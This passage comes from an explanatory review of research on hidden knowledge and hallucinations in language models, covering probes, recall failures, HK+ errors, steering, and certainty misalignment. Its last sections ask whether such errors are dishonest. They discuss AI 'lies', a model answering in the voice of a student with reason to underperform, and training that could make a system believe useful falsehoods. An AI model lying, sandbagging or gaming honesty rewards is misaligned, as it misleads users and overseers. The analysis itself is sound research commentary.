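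Gemma has the largest gap in K and the smallest gain from using the probe to choose answers. This can happen because K depends on how high every correct wording ranks, while choosing correctly requires only that one of them rank first. Suppose there are two correct answers and three wrong ones. If one correct answer ranks first and the other last, K is 3/6 and the chosen answer is correct. If a wrong answer ranks first and both correct ones come next, K is 4/6 but the chosen answer is wrong. Even when K is high, the chosen answer can be wrong if there are many wrong candidates. If a score orders each pair correctly 90% of the time, independently, a lone correct answer ranks above 20 wrong ones only 12% of the time.

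### Is the knowledge really hidden?

Unlike the external scores, the probe was trained on labeled answers, so its results could reflect facts it learned in training rather than the language model's knowledge. To prevent this, Gekhman and colleagues kept the people, products and other entities in the training questions out of the test questions. They also trained classifiers on the text alone, using either word statistics or the model's input embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer. On a balanced test set, these classifiers were right 49% to 51% of the time, no better than guessing, while the probe was right 64% of the time. Memorized facts are therefore unlikely to explain the probe's accuracy.

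The probe could also have learned from the labels what counts as a correct answer in this dataset, and the results from the text-only classifiers don't rule that out. Recalibrating one external score with the same labels wouldn't close the gap, because stretching or shifting a score doesn't change the order of the answers, and K depends only on that order. The team didn't train a fairer baseline that uses the labels to combine the three external scores, perhaps along with the probabilities of individual tokens.

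The study also compares the probe with only three external scores, while the definition requires it to beat every possible one. The team had tried asking the models to state their confidence as a number, but this worked poorly in early tests. They call their results a lower bound because a better internal score might reveal more knowledge, but a better external score would shrink the gap.

*Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, from another group, reports that correct answers often appear among the high-probability tokens when a model answers wrongly or says it is unsure. By the definition in *Inside-Out*, that knowledge is unexpressed but not hidden, since a score based on token probabilities could find it. The definition covers all such scores, but the experiment in *Inside-Out* supports only the claim that hidden states in these models rank answers better than three common output scores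 do.

### Finding the fact with a different prompt

Several of the same collaborators, but not Szpektor, later studied the problem without using hidden states, which let them include closed models such as GPT-5. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) separates facts that a model has not stored ("empty shelves") from facts it has stored but can't retrieve ("lost keys").

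Their benchmark contains 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model has encoded a fact, they show it the original passage, cut off just before the answer. For example, a passage about the Scottish band Love and Money lists three of its founders and stops at "along with bassist", and the model should supply "Bobby Paterson". A second version ends with a question instead. The model gets eight attempts at each version, and they count a fact as encoded if the model succeeds in more than half of its gradable attempts on either one.

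The model counts as knowing the fact only if it passes the same threshold on each of four plain questions. Two ask for the band's bassist in different words, and the other two give the bassist and ask for the band.

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encoded 95–98% of the facts. Without "thinking", or writing out intermediate text before the answer, they failed to recall 25–33% of them (the paper also gives 26–34%). With thinking, the failures fell to 11–12%. In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly, compared with 5–20% of the facts they hadn't encoded.

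The models had particular trouble recalling rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited ones. Among the encoded facts, it directly recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones. Reverse questions were also harder for nearly all the models, but this difficulty disappeared in multiple-choice form, where, as with P(True), the models could recognize answers they failed to produce.

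Calderon and colleagues conclude that knowledge that seems visible only in a model's internals may be knowledge the model can express in the right context. This would change the meaning of "hidden", because a fact could be missing from the answers to a short question and still appear in the output when the prompt resembles the text from which the model learned it.

Some of the gap between encoding and recall comes from how the team defined them, because a model can pass either of two tests for encoding but must pass all four for recall. A model that independently had a 93% chance of answering each question correctly would get all four right for only 75% of the facts. The definitions don't explain the whole gap, though, since GPT-5 recalled only 82.9% of its encoded facts on questions in the direct direction. The passages may also contain clues that help a model guess, although the team tried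 to screen out guessable answers.

The two accounts are compatible. *Inside-Out* compares scores for the same short question, so its gap would remain even if a longer prompt brought out the answer. Neither study applied both methods to the same facts, so it is unclear how many answers ranked first only by the probe would appear in the output with a better prompt.

### Why thinking helps with simple facts

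Reasoning can help a model recall a bassist's name, though it isn't obvious why, since there is nothing to work out. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B with reasoning on and off, measuring how often at least one of up to 100 sampled answers was correct. Szpektor is not an author of this paper either. Reasoning raised this figure for every model on both datasets, and in some cases nearly doubled it. It didn't help more on questions that needed several steps than on simple ones, so breaking a problem into parts can't be the main explanation.

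Part of the benefit comes from the extra computation. The team replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. The model's accuracy on a single attempt still rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of 1,000 difficult factual questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. A single copy of the sentence helped less, so switching on the reasoning mode doesn't fully explain the gain. Adding more filler eventually stopped helping, and no amount matched real reasoning across repeated attempts.

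The content of the reasoning also matters. When asked for the 10th king of Nepal with reasoning off, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a wrong name. With reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and reached the right one, Birendra. When the team turned reasoning off again and gave the model the list without the tenth king, it still answered correctly. Filler text of the same length didn't work. Across both datasets, giving the model facts extracted from its reasoning, after removing any statement that revealed the answer, recovered most of the benefit of reasoning.

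The model generates these facts itself and can get them wrong. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of the reasoning texts with only correct facts led to a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. Hard questions make both false facts and wrong answers more likely, but a smaller difference remained when the team compared reasoning texts for the same question. Keeping only the texts whose facts were all correct would have raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3%, though the team checked those facts with a web search, which a model answering closed-book questions can't use.

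## Wrong answers despite knowledge, and what they say about honesty

A language model can answer a question correctly under one prompt and wrongly under another that asks for the same fact. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (2024), Simhi, Herzig, Szpektor and a colleague used such cases to sort errors by cause. They count any answer that doesn't match the reference as a hallucination, and label it HK- if the model lacks the fact and HK+ if the model has it.

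1. The model sees three example questions with correct answers, followed by the test question. It answers six times, once with greedy decoding and five times by sampling.
2. If none of the six answers contains the reference answer, the question is HK-. If all six do, the model counts as knowing the fact. The team set aside the questions in between, about 5% of the total.
3. For each known fact, the team changes the text in front of the question and takes one greedy answer. If that answer is wrong, the question is HK+.

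For example, Llama-3.1-8B consistently gave "Polar bear" as the national animal of Greenland. But when the team began the prompt with "Create responses that are truthful and meticulously accurate" and one example question, about the author of *To Kill a Mockingbird*, the model answered "Arctic fox".

### How often it happens

The team tested Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on two sets of closed-book questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. The models knew about two thirds of the TriviaQA answers and one third of the Natural Questions answers. Across four kinds of altered prompt, they gave wrong answers to 4–24% of the questions whose answers they knew.

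The highest rates came from "snowballing" prompts, which first show the model three wrong answers, such as Berlin for the capital of France. A model that then gives another wrong answer may simply be following the pattern. The follow-up paper, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), which Szpektor also co-authored, dropped these prompts and added more ordinary requests for help. Its rates range from 3% to 14%.

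| Text added to the prompt | TriviaQA, % of known facts wrong | Natural Questions, % of known facts wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests (2025 only) | 3.7–5.2 | 7.1–10.6 |
| Instruction to be accurate | 4.0–5.3 | 8.2–11.9 |
| Request in the voice of a character | 4.1–5.9 | 9.0–12.6 |
| Story about a weak student, with typos | 4.2–6.4 | 9.0–13.9 |
| Three wrong answers (2024 only) | 10.6–18.3 | 15.7–23.5 |

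The two papers report identical figures for the three kinds of prompt they share, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first. HK+ errors are a minority of all errors. With the character prompts, Llama had 767 HK+ questions and 7,356 HK- questions on TriviaQA.

### Do the two kinds of error respond to different fixes?

If the labels are right, a fix that adds no facts should help with HK+ errors but do little for HK- errors. The 2024 paper tested this by adding an instruction to be "entirely factual and precise" despite any problems in the text. The instruction fixed 9–51% of HK+ errors, depending on the model, dataset and prompt, but only 0.8–3.2% of HK- errors.

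*HACK* used steering, which changes a model's hidden states while it is running. The team recorded vectors at the last token of each answer in 48 attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. These 48 were the best at separating right answers from wrong ones. The team averaged the vectors for correct answers (F) and for wrong answers (H), then moved each new vector (E) along the difference:

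E′ = E + α(F − H)

The team set α, the strength of the change, to 5. If one entry in the vector averages 0.6 for correct answers and 0.5 for wrong ones, steering adds 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 to that entry. Every question gets the same shift, so the shift can't contain the name of Greenland's national animal. If the model then answers correctly, the fact presumably came from its own parameters.

On TriviaQA, steering fixed about 13–21% of HK+ errors and 5–7% of HK- errors. At least 93% of answers that were already correct stayed correct. The gap between the two error types was usually similar on Natural Questions, but it was smaller for Gemma with the student story, where steering fixed 7.3% of HK+ errors and 4.9% of HK- errors.

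Part of the difference follows from how the team selected the questions. The model has already failed every HK- question six times, but it has answered every HK+ question correctly six times under one prompt, so almost any further change gives it a fair chance of returning to the right answer on those. The accuracy instruction fixed 17–34% of the HK+ errors that arose under prompts that already included a request for accuracy, which suggests that changing the prompt may matter more than the content of the new text. Comparisons with irrelevant instructions and random steering vectors would help settle this.

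Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap with a different test in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*. They call a wrong answer a "semantic illusion" if any rewording, instruction or decoding setting they try produces the right one. They call it a "confabulation" if none does and the model never expresses uncertainty. Seven published uncertainty-based methods corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they detected, but only 4% of the confabulations. The methods used only the original question, so they couldn't have copied an answer from the rewordings. The selection problem remains, because semantic illusions are by definition wrong answers to questions the model can sometimes answer correctly.

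### What HK+ errors have in common

Different models rarely make the same HK+ errors. *HACK* measured the overlap between two sets of questions as the number in both divided by the number in either. For the facts that two models knew, the overlap was 0.82 on TriviaQA and 0.64 on Natural Questions. For their HK+ errors on shared facts, it was 0.09 to 0.16. That is somewhat more than chance, which would give about 0.05 if each model got a random 10% of the same facts wrong. The errors that one model made under different prompts overlapped more, at 0.29 to 0.47.

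Even so, HK+ errors leave similar traces in the hidden states under different prompts. For Llama on TriviaQA, a probe trained to separate HK+ errors from correct answers under one kind of prompt was tested on another kind. It did less than five percentage points worse than a probe trained on that second kind. Probes often fail to transfer between tasks, but here only the introduction changes. Separating HK+ errors, HK- errors and correct answers together was harder. In the 2024 paper, probes were right about 50% of the time with the milder prompts and 60–70% with the snowballing ones, compared with 33% for guessing.

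A list of one model's HK+ errors is therefore of little use for training a detector for another model. Simhi and colleagues also trained probes on a general dataset that paired questions with invented wrong answers. Those probes were always worse at detecting a model's HK+ errors than probes trained on that model's own answers.

### How reliable are the knowledge labels?

The knowledge test gives the model three worked examples, but most of the altered prompts give it only one. Llama's prompt about Greenland therefore had fewer examples as well as added text, and either change could have caused the error. When Simhi and colleagues varied the settings of the knowledge test on 1,000 TriviaQA questions, the labels agreed 92–94% of the time on average. Agreement fell to about 80% when they removed the examples. Going from three examples to one is a smaller change, but only 4–14% of known facts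 become HK+ under these prompts, so even a small effect could account for many of those cases. None of the settings uses one example with no added text, a comparison that would separate the two causes. The snowballing prompts do use three examples, but those examples are false.

Grading causes a smaller problem. An answer counts as correct only if the exact reference answer appears within the first few tokens. A manual check in *HACK* found that this rule had wrongly rejected one of 40 apparent errors. For its later experiments on certainty, the team filtered out synonyms, near-matches and missing answers more strictly, which removed 10–45% of the apparent errors. The filters were deliberately harsh, so some of the answers they removed were really wrong.

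The second weakness is that six answers can easily miss a fact. The team sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which squares each token's probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model gives the right one-word answer a probability of 10% and a wrong one 90%. Sampling at this temperature lowers the right answer's chance to about 1.2%, and the question has a 94% chance of being labeled HK-. The same setting can make moderate knowledge look firm. If the right answer has a probability of 70% and a wrong one 30%, all six answers will be correct about 43% of the time. Some HK+ errors may therefore involve facts that the model only just favored.

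In *Inside-Out*, a probe sometimes ranked a correct answer first even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. *HACK* acknowledges that its own test would miss such facts. Calderon and colleagues showed that much larger models can also fail plain questions about facts they have stored. When Kim and colleagues tried more rewordings, 18–24% of their confabulation labels changed to semantic illusion. They conclude that a confabulation rate is only an upper limit on the knowledge a model can't access. But a single correct answer can be a lucky guess, and for the typical semantic illusion, the right answer came up in only 13–17% of the rewordings.

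HK- is therefore best read as "the model didn't produce the answer in this test". Mislabeled HK- questions mean that the papers probably overstate how often the model lacks the fact. They would also make HK- errors look easier to fix, so they don't explain why fixes work better on HK+ errors.

### Wrong with high certainty

Many methods for catching errors assume that a model is less certain when it is wrong. An earlier paper, *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025), which Szpektor did not co-author, reported high-certainty errors on questions that the models could answer correctly. *HACK* combines certainty with the knowledge labels to give four categories.

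| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| HK+ | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| HK- | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

The experiments focus on certainty misalignment, an HK+ hallucination that the model produces with high certainty. The team measured certainty using the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between that probability and that of the second most likely token, and semantic entropy. Semantic entropy groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread across the groups.

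Each score needs a threshold that separates high certainty from low. The team chose the value that minimizes the number of wrong answers above it plus the number of right answers below it. Suppose three wrong answers have certainty scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, and three right answers have 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95. A threshold of 0.4 leaves one answer on the wrong side, while 0.92 leaves two, so the team would choose 0.4, and the wrong answer at 0.9 would count as high-certainty. The team used equal numbers of right and wrong answers because the natural mix contains far more right ones, which would lower the threshold and make more errors count as high-certainty.

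On average, 9–43% of HK+ errors were above the threshold, depending on the model, dataset and measure. These results come from seven kinds of "realistic" prompt, although one is the student story with typos. High certainty was more common after instruction training. About 20% of the base Mistral model's HK+ errors had a probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the instruct version's had a probability of at least 0.9. The 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma was about as certain of its errors as the 9-billion-parameter version, or slightly more certain.

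If the scores for right and wrong answers overlap, some errors will score above any threshold, so the high-certainty errors could have been noise. To check, the team compared the sets of high-certainty errors found under different prompts. On Natural Questions, with certainty measured by token probability, these sets overlapped by 26–41% on average, compared with 5–14% for random sets of HK+ errors of the same size. This makes noise an unlikely explanation. The overlap is weaker evidence that these errors have a separate cause, because a wrong answer with a very high probability is also less likely to change when the prompt does.

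A common safeguard is to have a model decline to answer when it is uncertain. This misses certainty misalignment almost by definition, since these errors score on the same side of the threshold as most correct answers. A stricter threshold would catch more of them but also reject more correct answers. When the team compared methods, prompts that asked the model to reflect caught the smallest share of these errors, followed by methods based on certainty. Probes caught more, and a probe whose training data contained extra high-certainty errors caught the most, though it beat existing methods by only 1–5%.

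### Does the wording match the model's uncertainty?

Users usually see only the words of an answer, not its probability. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, tested whether those words reflect the model's own uncertainty. Szpektor is one of the six authors. They split a response into N separate claims and score each one for decisiveness (how firmly the response states it) and confidence (how consistently the model supports it when it answers again):

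faithfulness = 1 − (1/N) × Σ |decisiveness − confidence|

Gemini 2.0 Flash scores decisiveness from 0 to 1. To measure confidence, Gemini compares 20 further answers with the original claim. Suppose a response says that Obama is an American politician, "possibly born in 1961". If the first claim scores 1 on both measures, and the second scores 0.5 for decisiveness and 0.9 for confidence, faithfulness is 1 − (0 + 0.4)/2 = 0.8. The formula doesn't include correctness, so a firm wrong answer scores 1 if the model repeats it every time.

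The team tested 16 models on ten datasets and gave each level of confidence equal weight. A model that states everything decisively scores about 0.5 on this scale. Without instructions to express uncertainty, the models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54, and they often wrote decisively even when their repeated answers disagreed. The best simple instruction for each dataset raised the averages to between 0.50 and 0.62.

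The team's own method, MetaFaith, has a language model write a more detailed instruction. The best version describes the model as highly aware of its own uncertainty and gives examples of hedging. This improved faithfulness by up to 61% with little loss of accuracy, and human judges preferred the results to those from a simple instruction 83% of the time. Much of the gain seems to come from the examples. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, GPT-4o mini scored 0.57 with the simple instruction, about 0.69 with hedging examples alone, and 0.75 with the full instruction.

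These instructions can help users notice hesitation, but they do little to protect them from certainty misalignment. If Llama answered "Arctic fox" all 20 times it was asked, the most faithful answer would state without hedging that the Arctic fox is Greenland's national animal.

### Are these errors dishonest?

*HACK* calls HK+ errors "dishonest" because the answers don't match the model's internal knowledge. It takes the distinction between dishonesty and untruthfulness from Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, who define two properties of an AI system for any statement S:

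- **Truthful:** if the system states S, then S is true.
- **Honest:** if the system states S, then it believes S.

A person who thinks Greenland's national animal is the Arctic fox, and says so, is honest but wrong. If they said "polar bear" to mislead a friend, they would be dishonest, even though the answer is true.

HK+ errors are clearly untruthful, but calling them dishonest also requires evidence about what the model believed when it answered. Evans and colleagues don't settle how to assign beliefs to an AI system. They expect a good method to predict the system's competent behavior and to correspond to the computations behind its behavior, but they don't require beliefs to explain malfunctions. By this standard, Llama's repeated "Polar bear" answers are some evidence of a belief, while "Arctic fox" could be a malfunction. Similarly, a person who says "Tuesday" but means "Thursday"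 has said something they don't believe without being dishonest.

At least three things could have happened inside the model. Its hidden states may still have favored "Polar bear" while it output "Arctic fox", which comes closest to dishonesty in this sense. The new prompt may have changed the internal ranking too, in which case the answer was wrong but matched the ranking at that moment. Or the two answers may have been so close that the ranking was unstable. The HK+ label covers all three cases because it records only that the outputs differed between prompts.

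Steering shows that changing the hidden states can recover some correct answers, but it doesn't show that the model favored them before the change. A better test would use the hidden states under the altered prompt to rank the correct and incorrect answers, as *Inside-Out* did for ordinary questions.

None of this evidence shows an intent to mislead. Evans and colleagues define an AI "lie" without requiring intent, as a false statement strongly selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no pressure toward truth. One sign of such a lie is that the speaker would still say whatever served its interests if the facts were different. The HK+ experiments don't test for this, and it is hard to see what Llama could gain by saying "Arctic fox" under a prompt that asked for accuracy. In the student story, Bob does have a reason to do badly, since he needs only half the answers right, but a model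 that answers as Bob may just be playing the part. High certainty means that the model gave one answer most of the probability, which doesn't show intent either.

Another way to avoid the problem is to define honesty through behavior alone. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II* (2026) judges, under conditions set in advance, whether a response is appropriate given the information available. For example, one category of question tests whether a model invents a value missing from a document it was given. The result doesn't depend on what the model believes, but it can't show whether the model knew the right answer and gave a different one.

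Evans and colleagues recommend that standards for AI systems focus on truthfulness, partly because people can check a statement against the world without first working out what the system believes. They also warn that a rule requiring only honesty could backfire, because a system rewarded in training both for honesty and for a useful falsehood could earn both rewards by coming to believe the falsehood.
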